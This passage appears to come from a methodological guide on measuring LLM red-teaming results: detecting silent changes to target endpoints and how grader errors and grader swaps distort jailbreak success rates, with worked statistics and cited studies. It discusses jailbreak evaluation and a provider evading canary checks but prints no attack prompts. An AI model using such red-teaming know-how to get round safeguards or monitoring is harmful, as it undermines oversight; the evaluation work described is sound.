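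The postmortem describes worse answers but gives no figures on refusals or attacks, so it doesn't show whether the bugs made Claude easier to break. Either way, they would have breached the second condition. For a team attacking Sonnet 4 between 18 and 31 August, the share of requests going to the wrong servers would have risen from about one in 125 to as many as one in six. Anthropic's routing is also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. One attacker could therefore have spent a whole conversation on faulty servers while a colleague never reached one. To detect such faults, testers need to send their checks through the same platform and accounts as their attacks, and spread the checks over many separate sessions.

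### Detecting silent change

Testers usually check for changes with canary prompts, a fixed list that they send before the first attack and again at intervals. Answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a different answer proves little by itself. Testers need a statistical test of whether two collections of answers differ more than chance would explain. Such a test can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given kind.

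**Comparing whole responses.** Gao and colleagues devised a test that needs nothing but text. The tester collects several responses to each prompt on two occasions and counts, for each pair of responses to the same prompt, how many positions contain the same token. If the model is unchanged, two responses from different occasions should match about as often as two from the same occasion. The test statistic is

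(average match within the first set) + (average match within the second set) − 2 × (average match between the sets),

which should be close to zero for an unchanged model. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the tester shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and recalculates it.

With 25 prompts, 10 responses to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had watermarked or compressed to save memory. It also detected light retraining on 1,000 examples more than half the time. When the test had only characters to work with, not tokens, it detected every swap between unrelated models but only about three quarters of swaps between close relatives such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. This limitation matters for red teams because an update usually replaces a model with a close relative.

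**Comparing probabilities.** Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, which allows a much cheaper test for changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the prompt "x", asked for one token, and compared the average log probability of each candidate token on two occasions. They tried this on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models. The one-letter test scored a changed model as more different than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test, 87.8% for a set of 100 algebra questions and 50% for guessing. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with the one-letter test, $146 with Gao and colleagues' test and $332 with the algebra questions.

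Few testers can rely on this method alone, because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. Providers can also obstruct it unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens sent to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes with similar accuracy from text alone. They use prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so the model's answer varies between the two even at a temperature of zero. A tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. To find these prompts, they send short random prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They found at least one for 78% of 131 commercial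 endpoints. On altered open models, the method was 90% accurate, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year.

The simplest version of the test raises an alarm whenever a token appears on one occasion and not on the other. Its error rates follow from counting. If k tokens are equally likely and the tester takes n₁ samples at first and n₂ later, the chance of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

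If testers compare 50 initial samples with 3 later ones, and the model is equally likely to return either of two tokens, the later samples will all be the same by luck 25% of the time. With 10 later samples, this drops to 0.2%. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues took only three samples a day, but they averaged over up to five prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. That suits a monitoring service, but a red team with a two-week window can't wait four days to learn that its target has changed, and would do better to pay for more samples.

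**How often endpoints change.** Both groups also monitored commercial endpoints. The 2025 study checked 189 of them hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would have about a 3% chance of changing during a two-week engagement, and if testers used 13 endpoints, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one changing. The 2026 study found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days.

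These figures are rough. Almost all the changes in the 2025 study affected open-weight models, and the 2026 study chose cheap endpoints, so neither rate applies directly to a leading laboratory's own service. The number of false alarms is also unknown, because providers rarely confirm a change. The 2025 team contacted four providers. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The 2026 team could match one of its eight changes to a public changelog. The provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

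**Partial and permitted changes.** A fault or a gradual rollout may affect only some requests, as Anthropic's routing error did. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this case. Testers run their own copy of the advertised model, measure how improbable each returned response is under that copy, and count the responses that are far too improbable. Before counting, they adjust for shifts that affect all responses together, since honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts.

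The false alarm rate was never above 6.9% on the 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. The other three combinations all involved the previous release of the same model at the same size, which is the substitute most like an ordinary update. The detection rate for that substitute ranged from zero to 69%, depending on who hosted it and how long the responses were.

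Two older tests did worse under these conditions. Neither Gao and colleagues' test nor the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ever detected the 10% substitution once *API-TAIL* set the alarm thresholds high enough to tolerate legitimate differences between providers. The rank-based test compares one response from the provider with many from a local copy of the model, typically 100, according to *DiFR* (2025). It had beaten earlier methods at detecting a complete replacement.

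Red teams may not need that tolerance. A customer checking whether a provider serves the advertised model has to accept any reasonable settings, but red-team testers are checking whether the target is the same as yesterday, and the settings are part of the target. They can compare today's outputs with yesterday's from the same endpoint and treat any lasting difference as a change. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) similarly distinguishes scores from a classifier that recognises a model's style, which test which model is answering, from scores based on probabilities, which test the exact serving configuration. In its experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed between 2% and 7% at a nominal 5%. After eight turns of conversation, the detection rate was 100% if a substitute model wrote every turn, but only about 35% if each turn had a one-in-four chance of coming from the substitute.

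A test that identifies models can have very low error rates and still be a poor way to check that a version stayed frozen. *KBF* (2026), which uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint, flagged all 155 swaps that a provider might have had a financial motive to make, with no false alarms in 16 trials and none in 28 more in September 2026. Zero false alarms in 28 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. More importantly, the swaps were between distinct models. A changed system prompt or a new safety filter might leave a model's knowledge unchanged and still make the model much harder to attack.

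A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable if testers use it once. If they use it every day for two weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as a stopping rule. The tester updates a running statistic after each observation and raises the alarm the first time it passes a threshold, which is chosen to control false alarms while nothing has changed. A simpler method is to divide the permitted error among the checks. For 14 daily checks and a total of 5%, each check gets a false-alarm rate of about 0.36%. Each check then has less power to detect a change, so it needs more samples.

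**Deliberate evasion.** All these methods assume that the provider treats canary prompts like any others. A dishonest provider could recognise them and answer from the old version, or return stored answers from it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues consider this risky for the provider, because it would create inconsistencies elsewhere that might be discovered. Testers can make evasion harder by keeping the canaries secret and mixing them with other requests. Ristea and Mavroudis propose cryptographic attestation, in which the provider's hardware certifies what it is running. This would give stronger evidence than any outside test, but only if the provider cooperates.

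### From a changed output to a changed success rate

Most of these tests don't show whether the target's resistance to attack has changed, which is what red teams care about. The one-letter test can detect a single step of retraining, which may have no practical effect on security. But it would miss a new filter for requests about weapons, because the filter would probably let the letter "x" through as before. To detect changes in resistance, testers need to include attacks among their canaries, which takes far more resources.

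Suppose a fixed kind of attack succeeds 10% of the time at the start and the testers want to notice a rise to 15%. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of prompts on each occasion is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives about 680 independent prompts at the start and another 680 at each later check.

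| Success rate before | Success rate after | Prompts needed on each occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 4,700 |

The last row applies to a tester checking whether a model as robust as Claude Opus 4.5 was in the competition has become twice as easy to break. With only 100 prompts in each test, a tester would detect the rise from 10% to 15% about one time in five.

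The prompts must also be independent. Sending 68 prompts ten times each produces 680 requests but tests only 68 attacks, so it will not detect a change that affects only other attacks. Testers need fewer prompts if they send the same ones on both occasions and compare the results prompt by prompt, especially when some prompts almost always succeed and others almost never do.

Few teams can run hundreds of attack prompts every day. They can run a small output test daily or hourly and save the large set of attacks for the start of the testing window, the end, and any alarm in between. If the small test keeps detecting a change but the attacks show no significant difference, testers still can't be confident that the target was the same in both periods, because at 80% power they would miss a real rise to 15% one time in five. It is safer to report the two periods separately, along with the difference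 between them and its confidence interval.

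## How much does a result move when the grader changes?

Changing the grader can change the attack success rate measured on the same transcripts. The size of the change depends on how much the old and new graders differ in how often they miss successful attacks and how often they count failed attacks as successes.

### From grader errors to the measured rate

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a grader's errors with two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the grader counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

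TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The first term covers the real successes that the grader catches, and the second covers its false alarms.

In the invented engagement, the attack success rate fell from 13.5% to 8.9% after the developers updated the model and the testers updated the grader. Suppose the new model was exactly as vulnerable as the old one, and 10% of attempts really succeeded in both rounds. Each round then had 100 real successes and 900 failures.

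| | TPR | FPR | Real successes counted | Failures counted as successes | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, old grader | 0.90 | 0.05 | 90 | 45 | 13.5% |
| Round 2, new grader | 0.80 | 0.01 | 80 | 9 | 8.9% |

With these error rates, the whole drop comes from the grader. Of the 46 successes that disappeared, 36 were false alarms that the new grader no longer raises, and 10 were real successes that it misses.

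The new grader is better in most respects. It gets 97.1% of its verdicts right, against 94.5% for the old one, and the 8.9% rate it produced is closer to the true rate. The testers had a good reason to switch, but they can't directly compare the rates from the two graders.

A real improvement could also produce the same totals. If the new grader had the same TPR and FPR as the old one, a measured 8.9% would mean a true rate of about 4.6%, and the update would have stopped more than half of the successful attacks. To tell which explanation is right, the testers need to know how often each grader is wrong.

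*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true rate is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 33% for the old grader and about 5% for the new one. Attacks on the most robust models succeed far less often than either rate, so false positives make up most of the measured rate. If only 0.5% of attempts really succeeded, the measured rate would be 5.4% with the old grader and 1.4% with the new one, so changing the grader would make the model seem nearly four times as robust.

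Keeping one grader for both rounds avoids this problem if its error rates also stay the same. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, so it has the right sign but is too small. With the old grader in both rounds, a real fall from 10% to 5% would show up as a fall from 13.5% to 9.25%, a drop of less than a third instead of a half.

### Working back to the true rate

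Testers who know a grader's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 for round 1 and (0.089 − 0.01) / 0.79 for round 2, both 10%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in the same way.

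In practice, testers have to estimate the error rates from responses that people have also labelled. Only real successes provide information about the TPR, and only real failures about the FPR. If 10% of attempts succeed, a random sample of 200 responses contains about 180 failures but only 20 successes. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²,

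where m is the measured rate, n is the number of attempts, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes.

With 1,000 attempts and 200 labelled responses in each round, the standard error of the corrected difference is 2.9 percentage points, about twice that of the raw difference. The corrected change is zero, give or take 5.7 points. The testers would no longer wrongly conclude that the update had worked, but they also couldn't rule out that it had halved the success rate. More labels would narrow the margin, but it would still be 3.3 points even if the testers knew the grader's error rates exactly, because they made only 1,000 attempts per round.

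Less accurate graders require more labelled cases. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a grader has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 and gives a rate of 30%, getting a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide takes about 200 labelled cases, half positive and half negative, even with unlimited attempts. They recommend starting with about ten cases of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

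Testers can find a grader's weaknesses by labelling only difficult responses, where they expect most of the mistakes, but this gives a poor estimate of its error rates. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, checked an automatic grader that decided whether models had made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. For one type of prompt, 67% of its flags were correct in a sample weighted towards difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample.

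The correction can also give an impossible negative rate, which happens when the measured rate is lower than the estimated FPR. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, the FPR estimate for one catalogue used only three labels of the relevant kind, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about COVID-19 antibody surveys, warn that the correction often gives negative estimates. They also object that users often treat a test's error rates as known exactly, which makes the results look too certain. Red teams that test robust models are likely to have both problems, since a measured rate of 2% or 3% may be no higher than the grader's FPR.

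The correction divides by the difference between the TPR and the FPR, so it is least stable when that difference is close to zero and every error in the estimates is magnified. If the two rates are equal, the grader is as likely to pass a failure as a success, and its verdicts carry no information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology exam questions, with Mistral Large as the grader. The difference was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

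| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 |
| Grader's verdicts without correction | −12.7 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (95% interval −63.5 to +52.8) |

Correcting the result with shared error rates was worse than not correcting it, and the corrected confidence interval excluded the true value. Lee and colleagues had shown that testers can reuse error rates from one set of responses on another if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether a response is really correct. In Fiedler's data, the grader's mistakes also depended on which model had written the response.

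An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the success rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how the grader's verdicts on the other responses differ from its verdicts on the sample. If the grader is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the estimate stays close to the human-labelled rate. In Fiedler's biology test, this method got the direction of the difference right, but its estimate of +14.9 points was three times the true difference. Lee and colleagues point out that such methods are biased if the labelled responses are not typical of the rest.

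### How far graders disagree about the same responses

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that runs many types of attack against a model and counts the successes. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models and had two graders score each one. One was Garak's own grader for the type of attack used, usually a program that looks for certain strings. The other was Grok 4.1, given a general description of what counts as success.

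The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. The disagreement rate ranged from about 1% in one category to 97% in another. The success rate may change by less than the disagreement rate, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to 33 points either way. This figure reflects how often Grok disagreed with another grader, GPT-5.2, not the effect of replacing Garak's graders with Grok. The rate would move that far only if every disagreement went the same way. The researchers used GPT-5.2 as their reference because it agreed with one of them on 93% of 200 responses. By that standard, Grok was right 89% of the time in the 22 unstable categories, and Garak's graders were right 72% of the time. On attacks that ask for malware,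 the figures were 95% and 21%. Garak's graders still did better in a few categories, so replacing them all with Grok would have made some results less accurate.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders on 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, treating the majority verdict of three human annotators as correct. One grader was a classifier that HarmBench's developers had trained for the task. The others were small general-purpose language models given a short rubric. Gao reports each grader's precision (the share of flagged responses that are real successes) and recall (another name for the TPR), from which the FPR and the measured rate can be calculated.

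| Grader | TPR | FPR | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

A tester who switched from the HarmBench classifier to Qwen2.5-3B would see the success rate fall from 53% to 3% on identical responses. Testers are unlikely to make such an extreme switch. Gao did not tune the instructions for the three language models, which may explain some of their misses. The classifier also had an advantage because HarmBench's developers assembled these responses to validate it.

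Gao recommends multiplying the measured rate by the grader's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back successes the grader missed, so it works well only for graders that miss very few. The correction lowers the classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure, but leaves Qwen2.5-3B at about 3%. In the invented engagement, it would change 13.5% and 8.9% to 9% and 8%, which would still look like a small improvement that never happened.

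The HarmBench classifier did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tested four graders on responses from four models under five types of attack. People labelled 6,642 responses that another automatic grader had flagged as harmful, and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. The four graders were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip on a sample of these with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Changing the threshold for success didn't solve the problem, and neither did combining the graders, which sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

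For these figures, people labelled only responses that a grader had flagged. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the figures do not mean that graders are right only half the time in an ordinary test. But an attack success rate counts the flagged responses, so mistakes about them can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison, an attack that generates many responses and keeps the most promising had the highest measured success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision.

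Two graders can miss the same share of successful jailbreaks but differ greatly in how many failed attempts they count as successes. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared GPT-4 and a keyword search with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. Both graders missed 13.2% of the successes, but GPT-4 counted 4.8% of the failures as successes, while the keyword search counted 53.2%. With these error rates, if 10% of attempts truly succeeded, GPT-4 would produce a measured success rate of 13% and the keyword search 57%.

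The rule for combining verdicts also affects the result. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had a panel of five models from different companies review every attack that a first grader had flagged. The attacks targeted three Anthropic models, and an attack counted as successful if at least four of the five panel models agreed. Franco kept all the individual verdicts, which made it possible to recalculate the success rates under other rules.

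| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 was the most robust under every voting rule. But Opus 4.8 was slightly more vulnerable than Fable 5.1 when one vote was enough to count an attack as a success, and only a third as vulnerable when the vote had to be unanimous. The panel members also differed in strictness: Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the flagged attacks and GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%. A tester who used only GPT-6 Astra Pro could therefore count more than three times as many successes as one who used only Gemini 3.8 Flash.

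Graders often disagree because a response is only partly harmful. The graders in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) differed on whether to count responses that laid out the structure of an attack without the harmful content. If the written criteria don't settle such cases, each grader will apply its own standard.

Changing the grader can have almost no effect when answers need little interpretation. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to regrade stored answers that GPT-5.4 had already graded. The answers came from nine models on 22 sets of cybersecurity tasks. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. At least some of these tasks had fixed answers, such as true or false. Red-team evaluations in which a program can check for success, such as whether an agent sent a certain email, are probably more like these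 tasks than like judging whether an essay is harmful.

### Why an unchanged grader can still mislead

An unchanged grader can make different mistakes on different versions of a target because its TPR and FPR depend on how the target writes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems. Attacks succeed half the time on both, and the grader judges about 80% of the responses from each correctly, yet it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The grader's mistakes are equally frequent on both, but they are mostly misses on the first and mostly false alarms on the second. If the two systems were the old and new versions of one model, the update would seem to have raised the attack success rate by 14 percentage points.

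This is why overall accuracy is not enough to validate a comparison. Crayton shows that what matters is the bias in each rate, which is

b = FPR × (1 − α) − (1 − TPR) × α,

or false alarms minus misses, as a share of all responses. The error in the comparison is the difference between the two biases. In the example with two systems, these are −4 and +10 points, which gives the spurious increase of 14. In the invented engagement they are +3.5 and −1.1, which gives the spurious fall of 4.6.

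Graders can mistake a refusal for a harmful response when the model adds more text after it. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process audio, reports a human check of 500 of its grader's verdicts. The grader had raised 43 false alarms and missed only 3 harmful responses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. An update that taught a model to refuse more helpfully could therefore raise the measured success rate of attacks without making the model less safe.

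But the same style can also hide real failures. Franco read a sample of the attacks on Fable 5.1 that all five graders had confirmed. In about a fifth of them, the response began with a refusal or a disclaimer and then supplied what the attacker wanted. A grader that gave too much weight to the opening would miss these, so whether a grader overstates or understates the success rate depends on what the target tends to write after it refuses.

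Graders make more mistakes on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite the case of Claude 2.1. Both a rule-based grader and GPT-4 often mistook its distinctive way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, which they rarely did with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to unmodified harmful requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

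A grader may also treat models from its own company differently. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models graded one another's answers to medical questions. The choice of grader changed a model's rate of appropriate answers by up to about 20 points, which is about ten answers because each model gave only 50. The ranking also changed when the researchers excluded graders from the same company as the model being graded.

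Some evidence suggests that the target model matters less than the type of attack. Erez and colleagues found that Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed about equally often on all three target models, while their disagreement varied a lot between attack categories. But equal disagreement doesn't imply equal bias, as the example with two systems shows. If the type of attack does matter more, changing the mix of attacks between rounds could also change the grader's error rates.

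The size of the problem is hard to measure because small samples of labels leave the grader's error rates uncertain. In Crayton's balanced sample of 288 responses, the grader's false positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one type of prompt to 33.3% for another, but a significance test could not rule out equal underlying rates. Crayton then had a different language model relabel 300 matched cases. Two types of prompt differed by 9.3 points under the original grader's labels but by only 2.3 points under the new ones, a difference that could easily be chance. An attempt to correct another comparison used only 48 labels per prompt type and gave an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points, which is too wide to be useful.

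Using the same grader for every model makes a comparison roughly fair if the grader has the same TPR and FPR for each model. Many evaluators assume the comparison is fair whenever the grader is the same, and Franco argues that the panel's biases move all the rates in the same direction and leave the differences between models intact. But when Franco required all five votes instead of four, the success rate fell by about three quarters for Opus 4.8 and by only half for Fable 5.1. The votes alone can't show whether Opus 4.8's responses were less harmful or one of the graders treated the two models differently.

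Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the grader's error rates separately for each target, which takes many labels. Crayton calculates that distinguishing a false positive rate (FPR) of 20% from one of 30% takes 292 labelled failures on each side of the comparison. The same method gives about 280 for distinguishing 1% from 5%, the FPRs of the two graders in the invented engagement.

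## How does freezing the grader for each round work?

With per-round freezing, testers revise the grader only between rounds. This is a compromise between correcting a fault as soon as someone finds it and leaving it until the final report. Immediate corrections make verdicts hard to compare, because Monday's and Thursday's may come from different graders. But if testers wait until the final report, every rate contains the same known mistakes. Per-round freezing limits a known fault to one round at most, and testers can measure the effect of each revision because they know when it happened.

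Shorter rounds let testers correct faults sooner, but each round contains fewer attempts. At a success rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 1.9 points with 1,000 attempts and 3.7 points with 250. Rescoring and human labelling also take time whenever the grader changes between rounds.

### Before the first round

Testers choose a grader by running the candidates on transcripts that people have already labelled. They should compare the candidates' true and false positive rates, because a good correlation with human judgement can hide a large difference in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 language models' marks for 977 Portuguese practice essays for a school exam. The models' correlations with the human marks were similar, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

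The labelled transcripts should resemble the ones the engagement will produce, because a grader's reliability depends on the subject and the prompt as well as the model. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave almost every research proposal the same score in Zhang and Yang's experiment, but its scores still separated good from bad in a test on code review. Rewording its instructions restored some of the spread in its scores for proposals.

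Testers then fix and record everything that can change a verdict: the grading model's exact version, the sampling settings, the prompt, the rubric, the threshold and the rule for combining votes. They also need a rule for grader output that their software cannot read. *ACEA* (2026), a platform on which attacking and defending models compete, assigns such output conservative default scores. A different default would change the success rate even with the same grading model.

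Combining several verdicts from one model makes the result steadier but does not remove any bias the model has. When Sunkavalli averaged repeated marks from the same model, the averages became more consistent but no more accurate.

A grader that runs on a provider's servers can also become unavailable during a round. In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 had marked the Portuguese essays but not the English ones when the provider classed it as a legacy model and cut off access. A red team in that position could not finish the round with the same grader or compare that grader with its successor. Running an open-weight grader on the team's own machines avoids this problem.

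### During a round

If an attacker or a tester disputes a verdict, the testers log the transcript, the verdict and the objection, but let the verdict stand until the round ends. The log is more useful if it includes the evidence for each verdict. For example, users of *ACEA* can declare in advance which markers prove that an attack succeeded. If the software finds one, it counts the attack as a success and stores the match, so anyone can check the verdict later.

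Good records can expose faults in scoring. An earlier scoring rule in *ACEA* counted partial successes inconsistently, and the score for a battle of 30 exchanges added up to only 27. Under per-round freezing, testers would correct such a rule at the next boundary between rounds and recount the earlier results from the stored verdicts.

If a fault in the grader makes its verdicts worthless, for example because it has started to pass everything, the evaluators should end the round early, as they would after an emergency fix to the target.

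Testers also need to check that the grader has stayed the same, particularly if another company hosts it. *Who Drifted* does this with anchors, which are human-labeled items that the grader scores repeatedly. If the grader's agreement with the labels changes, the grader has probably changed. If the agreement stays the same but results on new material change, the system under test is more likely the cause. The method assumes that the labels remain a valid standard, so testers have to relabel the anchors if their own idea of success changes.

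### The bridge set

Between rounds, the testers review the log, revise the grader and test the revision on labelled cases. They then score the same stored transcripts, called the bridge set, with both the old and new graders. The target's responses in these transcripts are fixed, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the graders, even if the developers updated the target at the same time.

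Suppose the testers in the invented engagement, where the attack success rate fell from 13.5% to 8.9%, kept all 1,000 round 1 transcripts and now score them with the new grader as well.

| Round 1 transcripts | New grader: success | New grader: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader: success | 80 | 55 | 135 |
| Old grader: failure | 9 | 856 | 865 |
| Total | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

The new grader drops 55 successes and adds 9, so the success rate shifts by (9 − 55)/1,000, or −4.6 percentage points. If b is the number of successes that only the old grader counted, c the number that only the new one counted and n the number of transcripts, the standard error of the shift is

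√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which is about 0.79 points here. The 95% interval is about 1.5 points either way, from −6.1 to −3.1. It describes the shift that testers could expect on other transcripts of the same kind. For these 1,000 transcripts there is nothing to estimate, because the new grader counted exactly 46 fewer successes.

With the new grader, round 1 has the same 8.9% success rate as round 2, and the apparent improvement disappears. The estimated effect of the update is now zero, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the testers still can't rule out that the update lowered the success rate by about a quarter.

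The bridge set measures how much the graders differ, but it doesn't show which is right. People can find that out by labelling the 64 transcripts on which the graders disagree. With the error rates assumed earlier, the new grader would be right about 45 of them and the old one about 19, which would justify the revision. People also need to read a sample of the transcripts on which the graders agree, because both graders can make the same mistake.

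**Choosing the transcripts.** If the testers can't rescore everything, they should draw the bridge set at random from the whole round. A set of only the 135 recorded successes would include the 55 that the new grader drops but none of the 9 it adds, so it would overstate the drop, at 5.5 points. Specially chosen test cases can overstate or understate the shift. Zhang and Yang measured how much stricter a newer grading model was on 48 anchors, 24 of them deliberately clean or flawed, and on a larger pool of ordinary proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool.

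Sunkavalli found that 20 essays marked by both versions were enough to detect four of five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays. Pass-or-fail verdicts carry less information than marks, so red teams need larger sets. In the invented engagement, the red team would need about 230 transcripts for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. With 100 transcripts, the margin of error would be about 4.9 points, which is larger than the shift.

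**Separating revision from chance.** A grader may give the same transcript different verdicts on different runs, so some of the disagreement between two graders may be random. Testers can measure this part by running each grader twice. Zhang and Yang did this when comparing which proposals the old and new versions placed in the top 30%. Switching versions replaced 12 to 35 percentage points more of the selection than rescoring with the same version did.

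The old and new graders need to grade transcripts by the same procedure. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes exams that students take by talking to a chatbot. The original grader updated its assessment after every turn, and a different model later graded 40 stored conversations, each as a whole. Only 35% of the grades matched. Because both the model and the method had changed, the comparison could not show how much each contributed to the disagreement. If a red team's grader judges each turn as it happens, the team should therefore replay the stored conversation turn by turn for the new grader.

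In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) made this kind of comparison on real attacks, although they were not replacing a grader. They had used Claude Haiku as both attacker and grader, so they had GPT-5.4 rescore 178 stored attempts, without rerunning the target, to check whether Haiku favoured its own attacks. If partial successes count, both graders found harm in 89 attempts, Haiku alone in 3, and GPT-5.4 alone in 11. Replacing Haiku with GPT-5.4 would therefore raise the success rate from 51.7% to 56.2%. If only complete successes count, the rate would fall from 36.5% to 34.8%. Most disagreements were over attempts that Haiku labelled failures and GPT-5.4 labelled partial successes. Because a revised grader can be more lenient by one criterion and stricter by another, testers should calculate the shift separately for each rate they report.

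### Rescoring or marking a break

The safest way to continue a series is to rescore every earlier round with the new grader. Subtracting the measured shift from the old rates takes less work but is less reliable, because the shift depends on what share of attempts really succeed. In the invented engagement, the graders differ by 4.6 points when 10% of attempts really succeed. With the same error rates, they would differ by 7 points if half succeeded. Subtraction also corrects only the total. It doesn't identify which 55 attacks to remove and which 9 to add, so breakdowns by attack type would still be wrong.

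Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change and recommend a different response to each:

- If all scores have moved up or down together, testers can recalibrate the scale, for example by moving the threshold.
- If the new grader ranks the items in a different order, they should rescore everything or keep the old grader.
- If it no longer distinguishes good items from bad ones, they should not use it at all.

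The change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was of the second kind. The newer version was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so no single correction could have restored the old scores. Zhang and Yang's rule for telling the cases apart needs about 200 grader calls, but they chose its thresholds after seeing some of their data. They have since tried it on two pairs of commercial models, and it indicated recalibration for both. For the GPT pair, recalibration reduced pass/fail disagreement from 33% to 19% of proposals, which would still be a large error in an attack success rate.

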